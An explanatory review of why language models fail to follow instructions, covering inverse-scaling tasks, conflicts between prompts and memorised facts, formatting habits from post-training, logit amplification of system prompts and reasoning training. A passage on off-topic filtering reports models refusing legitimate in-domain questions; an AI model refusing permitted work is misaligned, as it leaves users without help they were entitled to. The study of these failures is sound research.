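| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | 64.8% | 69.1% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 24.4% |

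Without an example, the recovery is only partial. McKenzie and colleagues object that the largest model still scored lower than the smallest on two of the tasks counted as U-shaped, Resisting Correction and Memo Trap. The gaps are about 10 and 14 points, respectively. Scores on Redefine didn't recover at all.

The early decline is also hard to interpret. The 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion, so the 8-billion-parameter model also had nearly twenty times as much training text as the smallest. Most or all of the fall on Resisting Correction and Memo Trap happens between these two models.

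One solved example removed the inverse trend on all four tasks that still had it. This suggests that the larger models could do these tasks but did not infer from the instruction alone what the prompt required. In the illustration's terms, the example increases s and leaves m unchanged.

Adding a solved example to the prompt was less dependable than that result suggests. In the main test, Wei and colleagues drew a different example at random for each question. When they used one handwritten example throughout, the 540-billion-parameter model scored 0.2% on Pattern Match Suppression instead of 24.4%. McKenzie and colleagues gave some models many more examples. This raised scores at every size for Anthropic's models on Memo Trap and for Gopher on Redefine, but the larger models still did worse than the smaller ones. Wei and colleagues also note that users rarely include a solved example in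 their requests.

Adding written-out reasoning to the same handwritten example raised the 540-billion-parameter model's score on Memo Trap from 65.9% to 82.5%. The 1-billion-parameter model's score fell from 55.1% to 4.5%, probably because it was too weak to reason in steps.

### Passages that contradict what a model knows

Li and colleagues tested a related conflict in their working-memory study. One question asked which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to, and the accompanying passage named the Rolling Stones. A pretrained T5 model from Google answered Pink Floyd anyway.

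Li and colleagues compared two sizes of T5 and three of PaLM (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters). Within both families, larger models ignored the contradicting passages more often, before and after ordinary fine-tuning on question answering. The test used only questions that all five pretrained models could answer without a passage, so the smaller models weren't following the passages just because they lacked the facts. This makes the result better evidence for a size effect than the prize tasks. A larger model may still have stored the same fact more firmly, as the strong-prior explanation predicts.

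Fine-tuning could make the problem much worse or largely fix it. Removing most of the training examples whose passage lacked the answer raised compliance from 37% to 69% in the larger of the two T5 models. The same change had more than tripled compliance in the 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

The researchers then added two kinds of training example. In one, they replaced the answer in a passage with a plausible false one and trained the model to give the false answer. In the other, they supplied an irrelevant passage and trained the model to give the same answer it had given without any passage. They wanted the model to follow a relevant passage even when it contradicted the model's memory, and to rely on memory when the passage was irrelevant.

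After this training, the 540-billion PaLM followed contradicting passages 24 times as often as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, with similar performance on normal passages. Without a passage, its answers matched the false facts only 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% before, so it had not simply learned them. A large model could therefore learn to follow the prompt over what it knew without losing that knowledge. Larger models were more likely to ignore a passage under the training methods of the time, but different training could change this.

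This is difficult to apply to instructions because passages can contain errors, and a model that answers "Pink Floyd" could be correcting one. *Task Matters* (2025) reduces this ambiguity by telling models, in one condition, to ignore their own beliefs and rely only on the passage. All the models still did worse when the passage contradicted what they had learned.

### What newer tests found

Recent experiments still find that larger models rely more on stored facts, but they also show how much the result depends on wording and post-training. The broadest study, *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), tested 31 models from four families. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Other prompts covered athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' founders and headquarters, and countries' official languages.

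Across all the models and subjects, the rank correlation between parameter count and giving the memorised answer was +0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that larger models always gave it more often. Part of this correlation arose because some smaller models lacked the relevant knowledge. None of the GPT-2 models, and none of the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, could name a book's author even when nothing in the prompt contradicted it, so they could hardly favour their memory over the prompt.

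For authors, sports, founders and headquarters, the correlations were between +0.77 and +0.81. They were only +0.48 for capitals and +0.43 for official languages, which nearly all models above a billion parameters recalled well. The size effect is therefore weaker for facts that most models have learned, but it doesn't disappear.

Within the Qwen3 family, the correlation on capitals was +0.90 among the five base models and +0.14 among the six post-trained models, so post-training seems to have removed most of the ordering by size. The two sets don't match exactly, because Alibaba published no base version of the largest model. The base-model result fits the stronger-priors explanation, which predicts that the effect appears before any assistant training.

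Post-training did not always reduce reliance on memory, however. Averaged over the six subjects, it lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3. In Mistral's Ministral-3, instruction-following training raised that share by 20.9 points, while reasoning training lowered it by 5.0 points.

The prompt's wording mattered even more than post-training. After the false statement about a capital, the post-trained Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters never gave the memorised answer to an ordinary question. When the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, it gave the memorised answer 95.0% of the time. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the rates were 2.1% with the question and 95.2% with the continuation. Testing only one of these wordings could therefore suggest that large models nearly always follow the prompt or that they almost never do.

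Other changes to the prompt had effects almost as large:

- Stating the false capital twice led every Pythia model to favour it in at least 85% of cases.
- A short, coherent passage supporting the false claim made all 31 models more likely to accept it.
- A paragraph about plant cells, placed between the claim and the question, raised one Pythia model's acceptance from 29% to 93%. In one Ministral-3 model, the same paragraph lowered acceptance by 38.8 points.

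Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text, without the formatting that marks turns in a chat, and allowed only ten tokens for an answer. This kept the comparison even, but post-trained models aren't normally used this way and reasoning models had no room to reason, so the results are a poor guide to what users of these models would see.

Two other sources agree on the direction of the size effect. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which includes conflicts in code generation, reports that larger models keep more closely to stored knowledge. It also found more resistance on well-known facts, such as capitals, than on less certain ones, such as Olympic winners, as one would expect if resistance depends on confidence in the stored answer. *MillStone* (2025) summarises a 2024 study of 533,000 claims with supporting evidence, which found larger models more susceptible to knowledge conflicts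 than smaller ones from the same family. This finding is less clear, because "susceptible" could mean confused by a conflict rather than more likely to keep to stored knowledge. The 2024 study also found models highly receptive to outside evidence.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) retested nine of the prize tasks on three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4. More reasoning improved all three models on Resisting Correction. On Redefine, it helped Sonnet 4 and made little difference to the OpenAI models. On Memo Trap, Sonnet 4 did worse once it used extended reasoning, while o3 and o4-mini improved. The experiment varied the amount of reasoning within each model, so it doesn't show whether larger models do better or worse than smaller ones.

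Memorised text still misleads some strong models. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 popular riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models, all without a thinking mode, averaged 84.9% on the originals but only 50.7% on the altered versions. People did better on the altered versions, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the originals.

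To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked for the rest word for word.

| Model | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Original riddles solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |

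Opus 4.6, the more capable of the two Claude models, did much worse than Haiku 4.5 on the altered riddles. Across all nine models, the better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The strong-prior explanation predicts this pattern. But the prompts didn't include an instruction to avoid the familiar answer, so the test is more about detecting a changed question than obeying a constraint.

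Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many of the riddles as Opus 4.6 and still solved 86.0% of the altered ones. If the two models' memories of the riddles are about equally strong, the difference in their scores must come from how much weight each gives to the words in the prompt. The study doesn't show what in their training caused this difference in weighting. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 47.0%, so Google's models improved by 39 points between the two versions while recalling more of the original riddles.

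## Assistant habits that override requests about style and format

Post-training gives a model defaults beyond those it picks up from memorised text. An assistant tends to give advice in bullet points, comment its code, state correct facts and write polished prose. Most users want this most of the time, but these habits can make it harder to follow a request for one unbroken paragraph, code without comments or a wrong answer.

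### How a preference becomes a default

Models learn these habits from the example answers used in training. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators write these answers to a fixed standard. Advice from several angles comes as a list or in separate paragraphs, code has comments and meaningful variable names, questions get correct answers, and typing errors are rare. Training makes each of these answers more likely given its prompt. Almost no prompt in the collection asks for ten pieces of advice without a list or a paragraph break, so the training data contains many examples of the habit and very few of when to drop it.

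In preference training, the next stage, developers train a *reward model* on choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train the assistant. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested whether formatting alone affects such choices, using pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.75% of the time. In data from real conversations, people also favoured bold text and lists, though usually less strongly than GPT-4.

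*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test. Two people chose between plain prose and Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. They preferred Markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts, a sample too small to rule out an even split. Four of the five judge models preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. Developers who use judge models to label training data may therefore train a model to use more formatting than readers want.

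A small amount of biased data can make a reward model favour lists and bold text. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues began with a reward model that had almost no preference for lists, choosing them 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list, and although these made up only 0.7% of the training data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised the rate for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%. Assistants trained on the biased reward models then used more bold text and lists.

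A standard formula, set out by Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, shows how a slight preference turns into a near-certain habit. Suppose training maximises reward but penalises moving away from the base model. The ideal result for a response y to a prompt x is:

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y))

Here π_base is the base model's probability for a response, r is the response's reward, and β sets how strongly training favours higher reward. For any two responses, training therefore adds β times their difference in reward to the log-odds between them.

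In an invented example, a base model is equally likely to answer with bullets or prose, and the reward is 0.5 higher for bullets. Light training (β = 2) raises the log-odds of bullets to 1, so the model uses them 73% of the time. Heavy training (β = 10) raises the log-odds to 5 and the share to 99.3%. If an instruction to write prose then lowers the log-odds of bullets by 3, the lightly trained model complies 88% of the time and the heavily trained one 12%. As with memorised sayings, a strong default can override the instruction, but here the default comes from a reward.

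The formula applies to each prompt separately, so no conflict would arise if the reward model scored prose higher on prompts that request it. The habit of using bullets carries over to such prompts when they are rare in training, or when the reward model scores bullets higher whatever the prompt asks for.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a spillover of this kind. The company had rewarded a playful style for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, mentions of these creatures rose at almost the same relative rate without the Nerdy prompt as with it. Some of the resulting text was also included in the example answers used to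 train GPT-5.5. That model was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex. The habit can be explained without appealing to the model's size or its memory of internet text.

Comparisons with base models also suggest that post-training makes models less adaptable. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models were worse than their base models at tasks that require adjusting to information in the prompt, although they could still use examples in the prompt to perform ordinary tasks. The paper suggests that very strong priors may be one cause. Too much training on questions with a single right answer, or on particular benchmarks, could also explain the result.

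### Eight habits in reverse

The Inverse IFEval benchmark measures how well models break these habits on request. Zhang, Lei and colleagues listed common conventions in example answers, reversed them to get eight types of task, and wrote 506 items in Chinese and 506 in English.

| Type | Items | Habit it reverses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 90 | Questions have a right answer | 76 televisions a day for 20 days, with options from 1,516 to 1,519 |
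| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Clean spelling | One typo in the first sentence, two in the second, three in the third |
| Code without comments | 82 | Commented code | A database export command with no comments |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 198 | Lists and paragraphs | Ten fitness tips with no list and no paragraph breaks |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Correct answers | Ten easy questions, only five to be answered correctly |
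| Instructional induction | 154 | Stock methods for familiar problems | Two runners at different speeds finish a 400-metre path; how far did each run? |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | 108 | Instructions that stay the same | Several requests withdrawn before the real one |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | Reference texts that are true | A passage crediting H. G. Wells with *The Hound of the Baskervilles* |

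(The benchmark's own statistics give 198 items for code and 82 for formatting, but its overall scores only work out if those two numbers change places, as they do here.)

Judge models score the responses. The researchers chose a judge for each type, rewrote its instructions and added scored examples. These steps raised the judges' agreement with scores checked by human experts from 88% to 98%.

In five pairs of models from the same series, the larger model had the higher overall score in both languages, which is the usual pattern. For example, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 without thinking scored 40.3% in English, compared with 30.4% for the 30-billion version. This pair is the benchmark's cleanest comparison of size, and the larger model scored higher on all eight types in both languages. If larger models were more likely to keep assistant habits when told not to, this comparison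 should have shown it.

Thinking improved scores even more than size did. It raised the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3's score from 40.3% to 54.2% in English and from 43.3% to 70.6% in Chinese. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that thinking gives a model a chance to detect the conflict between the request and its habit.

The researchers also drew up to 32 responses to each item and kept the best. Four of the five models tested this way then approached or passed 90%. So the models could produce a compliant answer and usually didn't. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, have a useful way to express this. They split the shortfall between the ideal output and what a user actually gets into two parts:

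Shortfall = (ideal − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − what the user gets)

The first bracket is the *producibility gap* and the second is the *steerability gap*. On Inverse IFEval, most of the shortfall seems to be the steerability gap. But some of the gain from 32 attempts must be luck, especially on tasks such as placing an exact number of typos. Vafa and colleagues worked mainly with image generators and found that larger models within a family were marginally easier to steer than smaller ones.

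### Why some single types reverse

The averages hide a few results that run the other way:

| Models compared | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini → o3-high | Deliberately incorrect answers | 93.91% → 78.85% | 93.19% → 88.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Pro | Deliberately incorrect answers | 88.89% → 86.02% | 89.61% → 97.13% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct → Thinking | Question correction | 34.81% → 5.93% | 45.19% → 17.04% |
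| Qwen3-30B Instruct → Thinking | Question correction | 27.04% → 11.11% | 34.07% → 17.78% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct → Thinking | Code without comments | 85.37% → 79.67% | 70.73% → 82.93% |

OpenAI's small o3-mini beat the stronger o3, run at high effort, by 15 points in English on requests for deliberately wrong answers. With 93 questions, that is about three standard errors. But the gap in Chinese is only 5 points, little more than one standard error. The 22 models and eight types of request also allow more than 1,800 comparisons in each language, so a few gaps as large as the English one would occur by chance. The ranking of the two Gemini models also reverses between the languages.

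The wording of the English questions may also have lowered scores. Qwen3-235B with thinking scored 58.42% on this type in English and 94.62% in Chinese, on what should be the same questions in translation. One English prompt reads "you can only get 5 of them correct", which could be taken as a limit, or even a prediction, instead of an order to get the rest wrong. That ambiguity could lower scores as much for models that follow instructions carefully as for those that don't. In the reversed-instruction experiments on Qwen3.5, which asked for wrong answers more plainly, the largest model usually did best.

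The fall on question correction is less likely to be due to chance. It appears in both sizes of Qwen3 and in both languages, and for the larger model in English it is more than three standard errors, even with only 45 questions. It is also consistent with habit, since a model that has practised on thousands of problems with a correct option will tend to pick an option even when none is correct. Claude Opus 4, with thinking on, calculated that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, found that 75 was not among the options, and chose 45 as "a reasonable middle value".

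But question correction doesn't test whether a model follows a constraint, because these prompts don't tell it to reject bad options. A model that picks the nearest option is, if anything, following the form of the question too closely. The result shows that training for reasoning can strengthen a habit, but not that reasoning models disobey explicit requests more often. The habit isn't inevitable in reasoning models either, since o3-mini scored 62.59% on the English questions.

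Other failures have more to do with miscounting or vague wording than with habit. Claude Opus 4 included typos in its answer about traffic lights, but put four in the last sentence instead of three. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, told to describe 23 high-protein foods and strictly avoid bullet points, produced a numbered list, which the judge failed even though it had no bullets. The intent of the request was probably clear enough, and the list does look like a formatting habit, but the failing score makes the response seem more plainly disobedient than it was.

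The most convincing sign of habit is that Qwen3-235B without thinking ranked fifth on the ordinary IFEval but fifteenth on the inverse version. It could follow checkable constraints well, so a general weakness at following instructions can't explain its low score on the inverse version. Without results for base models, the benchmark can't show how much of the difficulty comes from post-training.

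### Turning up the system prompt

Dong and colleagues, who described the child that knows the melting point of iron, looked for a way to strengthen an instruction without retraining the model. Their method, *system prompt strength*, computes the scores for each next token twice, once with the requested system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then combines the two:

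Adjusted scores = z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def)

The first term, z_sys, contains the model's logits under the requested prompt. The bracketed difference is positive for tokens that the requested prompt makes more likely than the default prompt does, and negative for those it makes less likely. α sets how much of that difference to add. At α = 0 the model's output is normal, and at α = 1 the requested prompt has twice its usual effect relative to the default.

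In the notation used for memorised sayings, where m is the strength of the default and s the effect of the instruction, the log-odds of the requested token are:

(1 + α)s − m

If m is 6 and s is 4, the result is normally −2 and the default token scores higher. At α = 1 the result is +2 and the requested token scores higher. Dong and colleagues always took the highest-scoring token, so an instruction could produce two-thirds of the shift it needed without changing the output.

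One test used a persona less capable than the model. Each model answered grade-school maths problems twice, once playing a highly proficient student and once playing a student who struggles. A model that follows the second instruction should get many of the problems wrong.

| Model | Proficient, α = 0 | Struggling, α = 0 | Proficient, α = 1 | Struggling, α = 1 | Struggling, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
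| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.0% | 88.0% | 89.5% | 46.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.5% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 31.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.0% | 94.5% | 96.5% | 44.5% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 43.0% | 75.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 89.0% | 19.0% | 88.0% | 13.0% | 10.5% |

Without amplification, the Qwen models hardly acted on the instruction. The struggling student scored only 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5 points below the proficient one at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. When the persona's effect on the logits was amplified at α = 1, the struggling student's accuracy fell to 46.5%, 31.5% and 44.5%. The persona must therefore have changed the logits even without amplification, because otherwise there would have been no effect to multiply.

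The proficient student persona helps show whether amplification simply damages a model's arithmetic. At α = 1, accuracy under that persona moved by no more than 2.5 points in any of the three Qwen models, so the fall was specific to the struggling persona. At α = 2, amplification did damage arithmetic, and the proficient student lost 17 points in the 14-billion model. In Qwen, then, the instruction does seem to have registered but been outweighed. The test counts only right and wrong answers, so it can't show whether the resulting mistakes resemble those of a real struggling student.

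The gaps of 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5 points are far too small to establish inverse scaling, although the way they shrink resembles it. Every score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests 200 problems per condition, so the gaps would be six, three and one problems. After amplification, the middle-sized model complied most.

The difference between families is much larger. Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, dropped to 19.0% with the prompt alone, while the Qwen model of the same size stayed at 94.5%. Llama-3.1-8B dropped to 43.0%, against 88.0% for a Qwen model of about the same size. Size can't explain gaps of 75.5 and 45 points between models of similar size, so the cause must be training. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of post-training, which all five models had gone through, from that of the text each company used for pretraining.

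Olmo's assistant persona is weaker in some respects but not all. When Dong and colleagues told models to write as a six-year-old, aiming for a second-grade reading level, Olmo's text scored between grades 7.7 and 8.9, depending on the wording of the prompt, while Llama's scored between 3.9 and 5.6. Olmo was the best of the five models at getting sums wrong on request, but no better than Qwen at using simple language. This pattern is easier to explain if the models have a collection of separate habits than if they have a single "assistant prior" that varies in strength.

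The method's other results also vary with the behaviour. Before any amplification, short statements about a persona's views moved the larger Qwen models further than the smaller ones, with scores of 0.60, 0.69 and 0.76 out of a maximum of 1. On IFEval, where constraints rarely conflict with assistant habits, α = 1 raised strict accuracy by 1 to 8.5 points, but four of the five models performed worse at α = 2 than with no amplification. Tasks that oppose those habits generally needed values between 1 and 2, as one would expect if amplification is overcoming the assistant's training.

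In a test where an assistant should answer questions only in its own field, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, refused more questions both inside and outside that field than the larger versions did. It refused 65.5% of ordinary off-topic questions, compared with 33.1% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 51.9% for the 32-billion one. But it accepted only 53.3% of the questions it was supposed to answer, while the larger two accepted about 90%.

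Amplification can have the same side effect. At α = 2, Llama's refusals of off-topic questions rose from 17.9% to 80.7%, but its acceptance of legitimate ones fell from 98.9% to 43.9%. Replacing the default prompt in the formula with a description of the unwanted behaviour ("an overly helpful assistant that answers every question") avoided most of that fall. Llama then accepted 97.1% of legitimate questions and refused 55.3% of off-topic ones, though it refused only 3.5% of disguised off-topic questions. The method also takes about twice the computation, and it requires access to a model's logits, so ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude can't apply it.

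### Outweighed, or no longer understood?

Other experiments suggest that "registered but outweighed" describes some failures better than others. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used 2,500 prompts that each made a request and banned one word, such as asking for the capital of France while banning "Paris". On average, violations became more common as the pull towards the banned word grew. The ban clearly lowered the word's probability when a model complied, but lowered it much less, or not at all, when the model failed. In the earlier notation, these failures often had a small s as well as a large m, and amplification can do little for an instruction that has almost no effect.

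Dierking and colleagues created a habit themselves by training models on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, for example one individualist and one collectivist. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model and a Gemma model to prefer one side, and did this for both sides of six such value dimensions. As training went on, the models came to favour that side by default, even on topics left out of the training. They also became progressively worse at taking the other side when told to, although they could take either at the start. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect, which fits the role of β in the formula.

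The researchers then asked the models which of two answers expressed a given view. On most questions where steering failed, the model also chose the wrong answer here. They call this a "can't" failure. In a "won't" failure, the model recognises the requested view but still doesn't express it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost steerability and mostly kept the new default. A developer could therefore keep a strong default and still have a model that departs from it on request.

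The models may not have lost the ability to tell the views apart. The training, the steering test and the recognition test all used two-option questions, so a model that had learned to pick the favoured option every time would fail both tests. Some models that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, and lost that ability only with further training. The experiment did not compare model sizes, and it pushed the models in one direction far harder than ordinary post-training does. It does show that post-training pressure can reduce controllability without any change in model size.

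### The em dash

For years, users complained that ChatGPT filled its prose with em dashes and kept using them after being told to stop. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced that the chatbot would now avoid them if users banned them in their custom instructions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. Gizmodo reported that some users replied with examples of ChatGPT still using them.

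*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) tested bans more systematically in February and March 2026. Each model wrote essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics, first without restrictions, then with a ban on Markdown, and finally with a ban on em dashes as well. The table shows the number of em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Model | No restriction | Markdown banned | Em dashes also banned |
|---|---|---|---|
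| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

GPT-4.1 cut its em dashes by two-thirds under the ban, but its rate was still above the average of 3.23 in a sample of published human essays. The newer GPT-5.4 complied fully, though its rate was already low. Opus 4.6 is more informative because it used em dashes nearly as often as DeepSeek V3 by default but never used them under the ban. A model can therefore have a strong default and still override it completely. Opus also followed the ban when asked for 5,000-word essays, while GPT-4.1's rate rose back to 6.97.

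Llama 3.1 8B used no em dashes in any of Freeburg's essays, with or without restrictions. A test that only counted violations would rank this small model above GPT-4.1 at following the ban, even though it had no em dash habit to suppress.

Freeburg argues that models learn from Markdown-heavy training text to mark boundaries with dashes, and that post-training then amplifies or removes the tendency. The evidence for the first claim is thin, since the Llama base model produced only four em dashes in 8,186 words. The post-trained version produced none in 9,241. The large differences between companies, and between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, are stronger evidence that post-training is the main influence.

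By September 2026, some leading models had almost stopped using em dashes by default. The marketing agency Graphite had models write articles on about 10,000 topics, with no instruction to avoid any particular habit. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words, while Opus 5.5 used 0.015, or about one in every 67,000 words. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 88% below the human rate. These figures don't test whether models obey a ban on em dashes, but they do mean that a ban would have far fewer to prevent in these models.

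Other habits have not changed in the same way. Graphite counted 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as human writers, only slightly fewer than the 2,666 it found for Opus 5. Only 45% of the habits it identified in GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, appeared in both models. Druck suspects that developers target the habits people complain about, though the study can't confirm this. If he is right, newer models will look more controllable when tested with a ban on a well-known habit, such as the em dash, than with a ban on one that nobody has noticed yet.

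## Reasoning training and long reasoning

Developers do much of their reasoning training on maths and code, where a program can check the final answer. The reward usually doesn't depend on whether the response kept to a word limit or left out commas, so a model could get better at solving problems while becoming less likely to follow constraints.

Fu and colleagues built MathIF to look for this effect. Its 15 constraints cover word counts, keywords, language, formatting, and fixed openings or endings. The 420 maths problems range from grade-school exercises to the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Of the 23 models they tested, Qwen3-14B had the highest hard accuracy, at only 50.7%, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct had the lowest, at 7.6%.

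### Which size differences are real

Among the four larger Qwen3 models, hard accuracy fell twice as size increased, from 4 to 8 billion parameters and from 14 to 32 billion. Whether such falls could be chance depends on the standard error, which for a score p on 420 prompts is:

Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / 420)

This comes to about 2.4 points for each model. If we treat two models' results as independent, the standard error of the gap between them is about 3.4 points.

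| Models compared (billions of parameters) | Gap in hard accuracy | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 14 over 8 | 12.9 points | 3.8 |
| 14 over 32 | 6.9 points | 2.0 |
| 14 over 4 | 6.7 points | 1.9 |
| 4 over 8 | 6.2 points | 1.8 |
| 32 over 8 | 6.0 points | 1.8 |
| 4 over 32 | 0.2 points | 0.1 |

Only the gap between the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models is clearly real, and there the larger model complied more. Among six comparisons, a gap of two standard errors isn't surprising, so the drops in compliance from 4 to 8 billion and from 14 to 32 billion could both be chance. The smallest Qwen3, at 27.9%, is clearly behind the 14-billion model.

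These error estimates are rough. All the models answered the same prompts, which probably makes the true errors a little smaller. But the benchmark reuses only 15 single constraints, 30 pairs and 15 triples, so a model that handles one constraint badly can fail many prompts. This also makes the scores harder to generalise to other constraints.

The reuse may also explain why Qwen3-14B met 61% of individual constraints when a prompt contained two, yet 77% when it contained three. Fu and colleagues suggest that extra constraints may help a model follow each one, but a simpler explanation is that the 15 triples happen to contain easier constraints.

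Compliance also depends heavily on how hard the maths problems are. Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 73% of the grade-school problems, the highest rate of the four models in the table, but on only 18% of the AIME problems. Part of this fall may come from the limit of 16,384 tokens per response, because a model that is still reasoning when it reaches the limit hasn't written an answer that could comply.

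### Intelligence and obedience

Across the 23 models Fu and colleagues tested, those that were better at math mostly also followed instructions better. The correlation between the share of problems solved without constraints and hard accuracy is about +0.77. These results don't support their conclusion that there is a trade-off between reasoning ability and obedience to instructions, at least as a statement about models in general.

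The researchers also sorted four models' responses by whether the answer was correct and whether it met every constraint. Responses that did both were rarer than responses that did only one, which they read as a sign that models sacrifice one goal for the other. However, the same pattern can appear when correctness and compliance are unrelated. One of the four models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, solved 36% of the constrained problems and met all the constraints on 22%. If the two were unrelated, about 8% of responses would do both, 28% would only be correct and 14% would only comply. The same calculation also predicts that doing both would be rarer than doing only one for two of the other three models.

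The effect of constraints on maths performance is better evidence of a conflict. Adding constraints lowered the number of correct answers in 21 of the 23 models, but the drop was generally smaller for larger Qwen3 models. The 0.6-billion-parameter version solved about a fifth fewer problems with constraints than without, and the 32-billion version under 4% fewer. If greater ability made constraints harder to accommodate, the drop should have grown with model size.

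### What the training does

A trade-off could still arise during training, even if the most capable models comply best. Fu and colleagues compared three reasoning models on IFEval with the ordinary assistants they came from:

| Ordinary assistant | Score | Reasoning model trained from it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 90.4% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 81.0% | s1-32B | 58.0% |
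| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 80.0% | OlympicCoder-32B | 57.1% |

Losses of 12 to 23 points on 541 prompts are too large to be chance, and model size can't explain them because it didn't change. These losses are the strongest evidence in the study that reasoning training can reduce compliance. They don't show what would have happened if the training had also included practice with constraints.

The researchers then ran the training themselves on four base models. They collected about 18,000 correct worked solutions from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and trained each base model to imitate them. Some versions then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and others went straight to reinforcement learning without imitating anything. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were the most striking:

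| Training | Hard accuracy on MathIF | Average on maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.95% | 13.59% |
| Worked solutions | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 7.62% | 32.82% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48% | 28.39% |
| Reinforcement learning only, with a format reward | 14.52% | 24.80% |

The drop from 15.95% to 7.62% is about 3.8 standard errors, so it's very unlikely to be due to chance. The other three base models started at 10% or below and lost at most 2.1 points, which is within the noise. All eight versions trained on worked solutions ended between 7.1% and 8.6%. That may be roughly the score for responses that satisfy a few constraints only by chance, in which case the other three models' scores had little room to fall.

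The format reward was a small bonus for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer. Although it didn't reward meeting constraints, it recovered most of the compliance that Qwen2.5-7B lost in reinforcement learning. The recovery was 4 points, or 1.8 standard errors, so the result needs repeating. If the effect is real, part of the original drop in compliance came from responses that didn't clearly separate the reasoning from the answer. Fu and colleagues also found that models without such markers generally complied less than others of their size.

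### Does longer reasoning cause the failures?

Responses with longer reasoning met fewer constraints in all three models where Fu and colleagues examined this. But harder problems also need longer reasoning, so this doesn't show that length is the cause. Their experiment with the inserted word "Wait" controls for difficulty by lengthening the reasoning on the same questions, but it used only the grade-school problems and one model with 1.5 billion parameters.

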